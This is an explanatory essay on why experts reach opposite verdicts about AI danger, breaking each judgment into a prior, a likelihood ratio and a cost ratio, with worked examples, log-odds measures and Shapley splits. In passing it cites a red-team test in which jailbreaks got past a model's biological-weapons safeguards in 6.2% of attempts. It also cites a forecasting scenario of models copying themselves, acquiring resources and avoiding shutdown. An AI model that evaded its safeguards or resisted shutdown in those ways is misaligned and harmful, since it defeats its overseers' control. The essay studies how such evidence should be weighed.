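# Why people disagree about AI danger: starting probabilities, readings of evidence, and the weighing of costs

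## The three parts of a judgment that AI is dangerous

People who study artificial intelligence disagree sharply about how dangerous it is. Some expect AI systems to contribute to mass death or human extinction, and want companies and governments to slow development down. Others expect more familiar harms, such as fraud and accidents, and worry more that a slowdown would mean losing new medicines and wealth. They disagree both about whether a company should release a particular model and about whether AI threatens civilisation. On both questions, well-informed people look at the same published tests and reach opposite verdicts. A verdict here means a yes-or-no judgment about whether a system or a course of action is dangerous enough to act against.

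Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, separates a disagreement about AI danger into three parts. A person's verdict depends on how probable the danger seemed beforehand, how far new evidence shifts that probability, and how bad a false alarm or a missed danger would be. Doctors reason this way when they decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis, as do engineers when they set the trigger level of a detector. This method can help identify what two people disagree about, but it won't settle who is right about AI.

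Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of the safety tests that Gray Swan, an AI testing company, runs on new models. Its entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, dated 18 November 2026, reports a test of the model's safeguards against biological misuse. Testers sought help with biological weapons using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A single attempt had a 6.2% chance of getting through.

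Suppose two people, Ruth and Daniel, read that entry. Ruth concludes that the model is dangerous and that Google should hold it back until the safeguards improve, while Daniel concludes that it is not dangerous. Ruth may be thinking that attackers will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 6.2% chance of success, twenty attempts would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. Daniel may be thinking that a chatbot's answer is a long way from a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. But they might agree about all of that. Perhaps Ruth already thought such models could help someone make a weapon and Daniel already doubted it, and the 6.2% did not change either view. Or perhaps Daniel works in a laboratory that wants the model for vaccine research, and he considers every month of delay a serious loss.

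### The rule

Ruth's prior is the probability she gives to danger before she sees the test result. It is easier to work with as odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A prior of 2% is odds of 0.02/0.98, which is 1 to 49, or about 0.0204.

Evidence multiplies the odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the danger is real than if it is not. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a red team, a group that attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a success is nine times as probable with an unsafe model, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of safe models as well, the ratio is 1, and a success is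 no evidence that the model is unsafe, however alarming it looks.

Reassuring results work the same way, with likelihood ratios below 1, but they can be weak evidence. Kaur asks whether a test of 520 prompts can distinguish a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. If the model produces no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower a 2% prior to about 1.6%. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the AI company Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. Anyone who accepts that will treat a good score as even weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

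The last ingredient is the cost ratio: the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed danger. If holding back a harmless model for a few months costs one unit, and releasing a dangerous one costs twenty, the cost ratio is 1/20. The rule combines the three:

The verdict is "dangerous" when prior odds × likelihood ratio > cost ratio.

Suppose Ruth has a prior of 2%, treats the Gray Swan result as having a likelihood ratio of 5, and uses the cost ratio of 1/20. Her odds after the evidence are 0.0204 × 5, or about 0.10. This is larger than the cost ratio of 0.05, so her verdict is "dangerous".

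Odds of 0.10, a probability of only about 9%, are enough to justify delay, even though Ruth thinks the model is probably harmless, because delay has the lower expected loss. If she lets the release go ahead, she runs a 9.3% chance of losing 20 units, an expected loss of about 1.9. If she delays it, she runs a 90.7% chance of wasting one unit, an expected loss of about 0.9. Before she saw the test, the expected losses were 0.4 for release and 0.98 for delay, so the evidence changed her verdict.

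Daniel needs to differ from Ruth on only one number to reach the opposite verdict. With a prior of 0.5%, his odds after the evidence are about 0.025, and with Ruth's prior but a likelihood ratio of 2, they are 0.041. Both are under the bar. If he accepts her prior and likelihood ratio but thinks a missed danger is only five times as bad as a needless delay, his odds are 0.10, the same as Ruth's, but his bar is 0.20. Someone who hears only "Daniel thinks it's fine" can't tell which number they disagree on. One way to find out is to run a swap test, giving Daniel one of Ruth's numbers at a time and checking whether his verdict flips.

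### Why cheap false alarms lower the bar

The rule came into medicine as the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates and amends. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. For AI, H becomes the harm from a false alarm and B the harm from a missed danger. When the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. It drops to about 17% when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, to just under 5% when it is twenty times as bad, and to about 1% when it is a hundred times as bad.

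Doctors normally require different levels of certainty before treating different diseases, and this doesn't mean they are more pessimistic about some than others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, yet will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy on a suspicious spot in the lung.

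So a person can call for a pause in AI development while thinking catastrophe improbable, provided they expect the pause to do far less harm than the catastrophe. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that a pause would do little harm. If the delay holds up treatments for sick people, or lets a less careful competitor take the lead, a false alarm does more harm and the bar rises. The loss from a miss includes only what acting would have prevented. If a delay would avert half of the expected harm in Ruth's case, the loss from a miss is 10 units instead of 20, and her bar doubles to 0.10. Her odds of 0.102 now barely clear it. Much of the practical argument over pauses is about whether they would work, which this rule treats as part of the weighing of costs.

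### What has to stay fixed

None of this arithmetic means anything unless both people apply it to the same hypothesis, the same evidence and the same action.

"This model could help someone build a weapon" and "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100" are different hypotheses, and a person can consistently give 60% to the first and 1% to the second. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.) The 6.2% from Gray Swan bears directly on whether the model's safeguards hold but only weakly on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, so its likelihood ratio is different for each hypothesis. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on what makes an evaluation worth running, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) requires a test to be tied to the particular risk in question, including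 the path from the model to the harm.

A vague hypothesis also makes it easy to count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe this error in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. The risk of that event then enters the calculation through both the probability of disease and the value of the outcome. Something similar can happen with AI. Suppose an attack is 200 times as bad as a needless delay, and one in ten capable models leads to an attack. If the hypothesis is "this model could help an attacker", wrongly rejecting it is on average as bad as 20 delays. If the hypothesis is "this model will lead to an attack", wrongly rejecting it is as bad as 200 delays, but the prior is a tenth as large. The two versions give about the same verdict. A person who combines the smaller prior from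 the second with the smaller harm from the first discounts twice for the rarity of attacks and underestimates the expected harm by a factor of ten.

The evidence has to stay fixed because a prior is the probability someone held before learning of a particular finding. If Daniel had already heard that Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards leaked, his starting probability includes the leak, and he can't count it again when he opens the page. The action has to stay fixed too, because a false alarm that halts all frontier development does far more harm than one that delays a single model by a month. People who disagree about whether AI is "dangerous" sometimes have different actions in mind, such as a month's delay and a worldwide ban.

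### Disputes over a probability and disputes over an action

*Rational decision making in medicine* uses a threshold to connect evidence, which comes in degrees, to a decision, which doesn't. Two kinds of dispute get mixed up at this threshold. If Ruth puts the danger at 9% and Daniel puts it at 2%, they disagree about a probability, and one of them is closer to right, depending on the facts. If both say 9% but only Ruth wants a delay, they disagree about what to do but not about the model.

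It matters which kind of disagreement Ruth and Daniel are having, because the remedies differ. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sorts them roughly as follows: critical tests can decide between rival beliefs, data collection can clear up disputed facts, and translation can resolve a clash of definitions. When people disagree over values, more information is unlikely to bring them together, and they need something closer to bargaining. More testing can narrow a gap between Ruth and Daniel over how much a 6.2% break rate proves, but not over how much a month's delay to vaccine research matters.

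However, testing can hide a dispute over costs. Suppose two people agree that the odds of danger are about 0.102, but one calls a model dangerous above odds of 0.05 and the other above 0.20. A further finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to about 0.204, so both now call the model dangerous. They still disagree about what a delay is worth, and they will give different verdicts again on the next model whose odds fall between their thresholds.

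A dispute over costs can also look like one about evidence. Kaur calculates how much testing without a failure a decision-maker needs before approving a release. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds, thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and worries about a harm that would turn up once in 100 prompts. That regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure, while one who thinks an unsafe release is only 10 times as bad needs 458. These two could cite the same statistics correctly and still argue about whether the company has "tested enough", when they disagree only about how bad a delay is compared with an unsafe release. The number of prompts needed rises much faster as the harm gets rarer. For a harm that turns up once in 10,000 prompts, the stricter regulator needs more than 92,000.

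### Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

There are two practices for finding the source of a disagreement. One is to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the matter in dispute. This use of the word comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops and developed a technique called double crux. Two people look for a statement that they disagree about and that would change either one's mind if they turned out to be wrong about it. In CFAR's example, someone favours school uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and would stop favouring them on learning that uniforms don't have this effect. For Ruth and Daniel, a good candidate is whether a person without laboratory training could use the model's answers to build a working weapon.

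Sabien's *Double Crux* lists Aumann's agreement theorem among the ideas behind the technique. The theorem holds that two ideally rational people who start from the same prior, and who each know the other's current probability (and know that they know it), must end up with the same probability. Real people don't meet these conditions, but the theorem suggests that if they still disagree about a probability after a frank exchange, they may have started from different priors, or one of them may not be updating as they should.

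A crux also has to be something the parties differ on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition. The study had language models forecast the same event many times and compared their written reasoning. If every forecast of an airline's bankruptcy relies on the same belief about its cash, then cash is not a crux, however much it matters to the outcome. The models were bad at naming their cruxes in advance, and their guesses matched the real points of difference less often than a random shuffle would have. People may do better, but this result is a reason to compare two people's worked-out reasoning instead of just asking each what would change their mind.

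The other practice is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree run a study together and settle beforehand what evidence would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term around 2001 and offered the practice as an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile articles, though he credits Latham and Locke with a similar study in 1988. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls working with his opponent Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as an arbiter they both trusted. Their paper, *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), is about whether people make fewer probability errors when a question uses counts of people. More recently, 22 forecasters used the format to look for the questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk.

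Kahneman did not expect the method to change many minds, because he had seen how people explain away unwelcome results. Years earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about an effect they were both studying. He designed experiments, and she agreed in advance that the result he predicted would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she had an explanation that left her theory intact. When she tested his view, he did the same. He described this as gaining 15 IQ points when a result is unwelcome, and he thought people did it in good faith. Writing down a likelihood ratio before the test won't stop people from doing this, but it makes the change visible, so someone who said 5 beforehand and says 1 afterwards has to explain why.

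## How to calculate what each part contributes

Once two people have each written down a prior, a likelihood ratio and a cost ratio, they can calculate how much each number contributes to their disagreement. The rule works by multiplication, and it is hard to say what share of a product comes from one of its factors. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that produces it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 1 is 0 and that of 0.1 is −1.

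Taking logarithms of the rule gives a person's margin:

margin = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio) − log(cost ratio)

The verdict is "dangerous" when the margin is above zero. Ruth's odds after the Gray Swan test were about twice her cost ratio, so her margin was +0.31. Daniel had a prior of 0.5% and the same other numbers as Ruth, so his odds were about half the cost ratio and his margin was −0.30.

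A margin is the sum of three terms, so the gap between two people's margins is the sum of their differences on priors, evidence and costs. In this version of Ruth and Daniel's dispute, the evidence and cost differences are zero, so the whole gap of 0.61 comes from the prior.

### Evidence in logarithms

The logarithmic measure of evidence comes from British codebreaking in the Second World War. Alan Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which stayed secret for decades, explains how to add up many small clues about a cipher.

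Turing illustrated the method with a man who may have died of heart failure. In his made-up statistics, one man in five dies of it, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. This man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and he slept on the ground floor. These facts are respectively 8/3, 2.4 and 10 times as probable if heart failure killed him as if something else did. Turing took the logarithm of each ratio and multiplied it by ten, which gave scores of 4.3, 3.8 and 10. Adding these to the −6 for the prior odds gives 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 that he died of heart failure.

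He called a factor of ten a ban, after the town of Banbury, where printers made the codebreakers' scoring sheets. A tenth of a ban is a deciban. Margins are therefore measured in bans, and Ruth's +0.31 is about three decibans.

I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, spent much of his later career on the idea. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), he credits Turing with naming the factor and its units, and notes that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had written about such a logarithm in 1878. Good's later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, gives the method as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

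Taking the logarithm of the cost ratio puts costs on the same scale as evidence. Someone who thinks a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a false alarm will reach the same verdict as someone who thinks the two are equally bad but has seen further evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 20.

I. J. Good thought that a deciban, a factor of about 1.26 in the odds, was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice. He compared it to the decibel, roughly the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear. By that standard, the evidence in Kaur's example of 520 prompts without a harmful answer is barely noticeable. Its likelihood ratio of 0.77 is just over one deciban against danger, while Ruth's likelihood ratio of 5 is about seven decibans in favour.

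The evidence term can be split further into one score for each finding, but only if the findings are independent. Turing's calculation assumes that, among men who died of heart failure, those who slept on the ground floor were no more likely than the others to die in bed, and that the same was true of men who died of something else. If two red teams attack a model with the same jailbreaks, the second team's success adds little evidence to the first team's, so adding both scores in full counts much of the evidence twice.

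### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether a company should hold back a new model, and each can state all three numbers.

| | Ana | Ben | Difference in bans | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 19% |
| Cost ratio | 1/20 | 1/9 | 0.35 | 17% |
| Margin | +1.05 | −1.04 | 2.09 | 100% |

Ana's prior odds are 1/9, and the evidence raises them to 0.56, about eleven times her cost ratio. Ben's prior odds are about 0.005, and the evidence raises them to 0.01, less than a tenth of his cost ratio. Ana now puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 36%, and Ben puts it at 1%.

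The prior accounts for almost two-thirds of the gap. The contributions of the evidence and the costs differ by only half a deciban, which is too close to rank them. These percentages depend on the estimates used to calculate them. If Ben considered any prior from 0.2% to 1% reasonable, the prior's share could be anywhere from 70% down to 58%, but it would still be the largest.

These shares measure how far apart Ana and Ben are, and the swap test checks what would change a verdict. Ben's odds after the evidence are 0.01, and he needs odds of 0.11, his cost ratio, to reach a verdict of "dangerous". With Ana's prior, his odds would be 0.22, so his verdict would flip. With her likelihood ratio, they would be only 0.025. With her cost ratio, he would need odds of only 0.05, but his would still be 0.01. Even with both her likelihood ratio and her cost ratio, his odds would be 0.025, which is below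 0.05. Likewise, Ben's prior is the only one of his numbers that would change Ana's verdict.

So even if Ana persuaded Ben to read the test result exactly as she does, they would still disagree about the model. To change his verdict through evidence alone, she would need another finding that Ben considers just over 11 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is not. Otherwise, they would do better to discuss why she started at 10% and he started at 0.5%.

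### Cara and Dan

The shares are harder to interpret when the differences partly cancel out. Cara has prior odds of 0.01, assigns the evidence a likelihood ratio of 10, and thinks a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Dan has prior odds of 0.1, assigns the evidence a likelihood ratio of 2, and thinks a missed danger is twice as bad as a false alarm.

After the evidence, Cara's odds of danger are 0.1, a probability of 9%, and Dan's are 0.2, a probability of 17%. Dan gave danger a higher probability than Cara did at the start, and he still does. Yet Cara judges the model dangerous, because her odds are ten times her cost ratio of 0.01, and Dan judges it not dangerous, because his odds are below his cost ratio of 0.5.

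Cara's margin is +1.00 and Dan's is −0.40, a gap of 1.40. The prior contributes −1.00 to this gap, the evidence 0.70 and the costs 1.70, or −72%, 50% and 122%. The prior's share is negative because Dan's higher prior brings the two margins closer together than they would be if both had started from the same odds. Percentages like these become more extreme as the gap shrinks, because the same differences are divided by a smaller number, so it is clearer to give the differences in bans.

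If Dan used Cara's likelihood ratio, his odds would rise to 1, above the 0.5 he requires. If he used her cost ratio, the odds he requires would fall to 0.01, below his current 0.2. Either change alone would flip his verdict, so the disagreement has no single cause. Using her prior would only lower his odds to 0.02 and make him surer that the model is safe. But if Cara used Dan's numbers one at a time, only his cost ratio would change her verdict. The swap test is worth running in both directions because one direction can miss something.

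The largest difference between two people doesn't always decide the verdict. Suppose Cara had started with prior odds of 0.001 and read the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 20. Her posterior odds would be 0.02, still above her cost ratio, so her verdict would still be "dangerous". Her largest difference with Dan would be the prior, where they would differ by a factor of 100, compared with 50 for costs and 10 for evidence. But giving Dan her prior still wouldn't flip his verdict, while giving him either her likelihood ratio or her cost ratio would.

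### Averaging over every order

If several swaps can flip a verdict, the effect of each depends on which others have already happened. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide the credit in such cases. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it for a player, one takes every order in which the players could join, finds how much that player adds on joining in each, and averages that player's contributions (MathWorld, *Shapley Value*).

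Here the players are Cara's three numbers, and each joins by replacing Dan's corresponding number. A change in Dan's verdict from "not dangerous" to "dangerous" counts as +1, and a change back counts as −1.

| Order in which Dan adopts Cara's numbers | Prior | Evidence | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, evidence, costs | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Prior, costs, evidence | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Evidence, prior, costs | −1 | +1 | +1 |
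| Evidence, costs, prior | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Costs, prior, evidence | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Costs, evidence, prior | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

Costs flip the verdict to "dangerous" in five of the six orders, and evidence does so in two. The prior matters in only one, where Dan has already adopted Cara's likelihood ratio and her lower prior changes his verdict back. Averaged over the six orders, the contributions add up to 1, the whole change in the verdict. The averages are the same if Cara adopts Dan's numbers instead, which is an advantage over the swap test. For Ana and Ben, the same calculation attributes the whole change to the prior, although the prior accounts for only 64% of the gap between their margins.

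The Shapley value can also divide up the gap between the margins. Each swap adds the same number of bans whenever it happens, so the order makes no difference and the Shapley values are the three differences in bans. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for the naive Bayes classifier, a statistical model that adds up the log odds from separate pieces of evidence. In that model, the contributions in log odds differ from the Shapley values only by a fixed shift.

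So Cara and Dan's disagreement has one Shapley split for the margin and another for the verdict. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same thing in models that lenders might use to accept or reject credit applications. They compared Shapley values for the log odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision of the same model. A factor could count in favour of an outcome on one measure and against it on another, and the most important factor could change. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) has another example, in which factors rank differently for log odds than for probability.

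Kumar and Chandran also found that the split of a yes-or-no decision can jump when a small change carries someone over the threshold. For example, if Cara's cost ratio rose from 0.019 to 0.021, neither her verdict nor Dan's would change, and her margin would fall by less than half a deciban. But the evidence's share of the credit would double from 1/3 to 2/3, and the costs' share would fall from 5/6 to 2/3. So fractions like 5/6 are less exact than they look. The split in bans is steadier and measures how far apart two people are, while the split of the verdict helps explain why their verdicts differ.

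### Percentage points and log odds

Whether a disagreement looks large or small can depend entirely on the scale used. Moving from 0.1% to 1% and moving from 50% to 50.9% are both rises of 0.9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about ten, while the second increases them by less than 4%.

Good argues that a change in probability is a poor measure of evidence. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are both 25 percentage points. The first requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, but no finite amount of evidence could produce the second, because it ends in certainty.

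The same problem appears in Ana and Ben's numbers. If Ben changed his likelihood ratio from 2 to 5, his probability of danger would rise by 1.5 percentage points. If he had already adopted Ana's prior, the same change would raise it by 17.5 points. On the log scale, the change adds 0.40 bans in both cases.

The choice of scale affects how to read real forecasts of AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters how their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 would change if METR or a similar testing organisation found by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median update was from 22.9% to 30.5% among the more concerned forecasters, and from 0.1% to 0.25% among the skeptics.

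The concerned group's update is about fifty times as large as the skeptics' in percentage points. But it implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, compared with 2.5 for the skeptics, so the skeptics would treat the finding as stronger evidence. Individual forecasters varied a lot around these medians, and two in the concerned group said the finding would make them much less worried.

The midpoint between two forecasts also depends on the scale. By the end of the study, the median forecast was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. The midpoint is about 10% in percentage points but about 1.7% in log odds. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms in their measures for comparing questions, arguing that probabilities are "more multiplicative than additive".

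Log odds are useful for questions about evidence, such as how strong a finding would have to be to bring two people into agreement. Percentage points are better for deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm and a policy would halve its probability. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% increases the expected harm the policy prevents by 4.5 units, and so does raising it from 20% to 20.9%.

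Log odds can also exaggerate differences between very small probabilities, which people find hard to estimate. One of the skeptics in the study went from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, a change of two bans, which is more than the difference between Ana's and Ben's priors. This forecaster described arguing endlessly over the number of zeroes and revising it "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another had typed one in ten million instead of one in a million, an error of one ban. A prior of exactly zero has no logarithm, and no evidence could change it.

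Two people who share a cost ratio reach different verdicts only if that ratio lies between their odds. One of the skeptics thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". Those probabilities are 24 percentage points, or 1.5 bans, apart, but two people who held them would both favor acting if their thresholds were below 1%.

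## What a verdict by itself cannot reveal

Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan all wrote down their numbers. In public arguments about AI, people usually give only a verdict, and nobody can work back from a verdict to the numbers behind it.

Ruth gave danger a prior of 2% and thought a missed danger twenty times as bad as a needless delay. Petra's prior odds and cost ratio are both ten times Ruth's. She gives danger a prior of 17% (odds of 0.204) and thinks a missed danger only twice as bad as a needless delay (a cost ratio of 1/2). After a test result with a likelihood ratio of 5, both say "dangerous", because Ruth's odds are 0.102 against a bar of 0.05 and Petra's are 1.02 against a bar of 0.5.

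They will agree about every other result too. Multiplying both sides of the rule by the same positive number never changes which side is larger, so for any factor k:

(k × prior odds) × likelihood ratio > k × cost ratio exactly when prior odds × likelihood ratio > cost ratio

Ruth and Petra both call the model dangerous when the likelihood ratio exceeds 2.45, which is the cost ratio divided by the prior odds. An observer could watch them react to a thousand test results without learning which was the pessimist and which was the cautious one. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that several sets of numbers fit the data equally well. Multiplying both the prior odds and the cost ratio by 100 instead of ten gives a third person whose verdicts also match Ruth's, though she thinks the model is probably dangerous (67%) and considers a needless delay five times as bad as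 a missed danger.

### Hearing tests and bets

Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments where listeners reported whether they had heard a faint tone. In signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, a listener says "yes" once the likelihood ratio of the sensation passes a level called the criterion. The best criterion is the cost ratio divided by the prior odds, so Ruth's 2.45 is a criterion.

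Suppose one listener detects 84% of real tones and also reports a tone in 16% of silent trials, while another detects 97.7% and reports a tone in 50% of silent trials. On the theory's standard assumptions, their hearing is equally good. The second listener says "yes" on much weaker evidence, at a likelihood ratio of about one-seventh instead of 1. Her answers could mean either that she expects a tone in seven trials out of eight or that she thinks a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm.

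In a hearing test, the experimenter can separate how well a listener hears from how readily they report a tone, because she knows which trials contained one. She can also set the prior, by choosing how often to play the tone, and the costs, by paying for correct answers. In a dispute about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, nobody knows the answer yet or can set the participants' priors and costs.

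Bets carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts because the stakes can vary, but they have a related flaw. A bet shows how probable someone thinks an event is only if the prize is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. When its worth depends on the event, economists call the person's utility state-dependent. If Ana thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance but expects money to be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards, she will bet like someone who puts the chance at 1.1%.

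In a 1990 paper, the statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to show that even ordinary bets can have this problem. In a simplified version of their example, someone thinks two outcomes are equally probable. A dollar will buy 100 yen under the first and 200 under the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her under both, her dollar bets will imply a probability of 50% for each. But a yen is worth twice as much to her under the first outcome, so an observer who assumed its value to her was constant would infer from her yen bets that she gave the first outcome a probability of 67%. Her choices alone don't reveal which currency has the constant value.

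The economist Edi Karni and his co-authors proposed also using people's choices in hypothetical situations where the probabilities are stated. For AI, that would mean asking Ruth whether she would delay a model if she knew it had a 5% chance of being dangerous. Her answer depends on her cost ratio but not on her own prior.

### Where the prior stops

Even if Ana and Ben each give a prior and a likelihood ratio, how much of their disagreement comes from the prior depends on when the prior is set, since it already reflects any evidence they saw before then.

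Ana began at 10% and Ben at 0.5%, and the prior made up 64% of the gap between their margins. But perhaps both were at 0.5% five years earlier and then read the same reports about AI, which Ana treated as evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 22 and Ben did not count as evidence either way. Measured from five years ago, their priors are identical and the evidence makes up 83% of the gap. The total gap is still 2.09 bans, and costs still make up 17% of it, because the earlier starting point only reclassifies the difference in priors as a difference over evidence.

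Saying that Ana and Ben "have different priors" is incomplete without a date. It may mean that they have different intuitions about new technology, or only that they reached different conclusions about earlier evidence before the starting date. An earlier starting date makes the comparison more informative, but people remember their old probabilities badly, and few wrote them down.

Overlapping evidence is also hard to divide. Suppose a second team tries nearly the same jailbreaks as Kaur's red team, whose success has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the first team succeeded, the second will succeed 99% of the time with a dangerous model and 90% of the time with a safe one, because it is mostly repeating the attack. Its success therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, and the two successes together have a ratio of 9.9. Multiplying 9 by 9 would give 81 and raise Ruth's probability from 2%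 to 62%, when it should rise only to 17%.

The credit for overlapping findings also depends on their order. Whichever report someone reads first gets the likelihood ratio of 9, and the other gets 1.1. If Ana and Ben read the two reports in opposite orders, they could disagree about which was important while drawing the same conclusion from both. Asking for one likelihood ratio for the whole set of findings is safer.

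### Caution inside a probability

The rule treats the prior, the evidence and the costs as separate inputs, but people don't always keep them apart. If Ruth believes the danger is 2% but reports 10%, because understating a risk feels irresponsible, her caution is counted twice, in both her inflated prior and her cost ratio of 1/20. Her reported odds of 0.11 exceed that ratio before anyone has tested the model. If we compared her with someone who honestly reports 2%, the swap test would attribute the difference to the prior when it comes from costs.

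The mixing can go the other way. An employee whose bonus depends on a release may sincerely find a bad test result unconvincing, so a cost affects the likelihood ratio. Priors can also affect how people read evidence, as when Kahneman and Treisman each found a quick explanation for an unwelcome result. People who do this usually don't know it, so asking them to be honest won't remove the problem.

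Asking for the same quantity in two ways can reveal inconsistent answers. If Ruth puts the danger at 10% but says she would allow the release if an infallible source told her the danger was 10%, then either her stated probability or the cost ratio she claims is wrong.

### What numbers can add to a verdict

We learn much more from a verdict when we also know the probability behind it. If Ruth would release the model at a 2% probability of danger and delay it at 9%, she must think a missed danger is between about 10 and 49 times as bad as a needless delay, because the odds against danger are about 10 to 1 at 9% and 49 to 1 at 2%. More verdicts at probabilities in between would narrow the range.

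Conditional forecasts reveal the likelihood ratio a person assigns to a finding. If someone gives their probability of danger now and the probability they would give after the finding, the ratio is the odds for the second probability divided by the odds for the first. The 22 forecasters in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave probabilities of this kind.

Such forecasts can also show that a person's numbers are inconsistent. Ruth's probability before the test must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If she starts at 2% and would move to 9.3% after a successful jailbreak, she can't consistently put the chance of success above about 22%. If she put it at 30%, that result alone would contribute 2.8 percentage points to the average, more than the 2% she started with.

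Verdicts without numbers can still help explain a disagreement when two people judge many similar cases. If Ruth and Daniel read every result identically and differ only in their priors and cost ratios, their margins always differ by the same amount, so one of them is always quicker to say "dangerous". That constant difference can't explain why Ruth alone calls one model dangerous and Daniel alone calls a similar model dangerous. If that happens, they must be reading at least some of the evidence differently.

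### Precedents from police, courts and medicine

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which expand on impact. The police said they needed bullets that would stop an attacker, while opponents said the new ones would cause needless injuries. Both sides had ballistics experts, whose verdicts on the bullets combined judgments about how a bullet behaves with judgments about how much each effect matters.

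In a 1976 article in *Science*, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described how they separated the two. They asked city officials and members of the public how much weight to give to stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. They asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those three properties, and then combined the weights and ratings with a formula. The bullet with the best score was a hollow-point with more stopping power than the standard one, which didn't cause worse injuries or endanger bystanders more, and the city council accepted it.

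The Denver dispute was easier to settle than most disputes about AI. The city had many bullets to choose from, and one of them was better for both sides. The experts were also rating properties that can be measured by firing bullets into gelatin, and it is much harder to estimate the chance that a new model will help an attacker.

The same idea lay behind the proposal for a science court, in which scientists acting as judges would rule on the factual part of a controversy and leave the values to others. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) uses the hypothetical claim that apple juice is harmful at five gallons per person per year. The stated dose makes the claim specific enough to test, but Mazur warns that it is inherently hard to show that an effect doesn't exist. If the judges find no harm, the parties still have to decide how much proof of safety to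 demand, and that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

US Supreme Court justices don't report probabilities, so Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, tried to infer what explained the justices' votes from 1953 to 2008. In their model, which uses the same rule as Ruth's, a justice votes for the plaintiff when the likelihood ratio of the case information exceeds the justice's threshold odds divided by the prior odds. Iaryczower and Shum acknowledge that a single justice's votes would not be enough to separate ideology from information.

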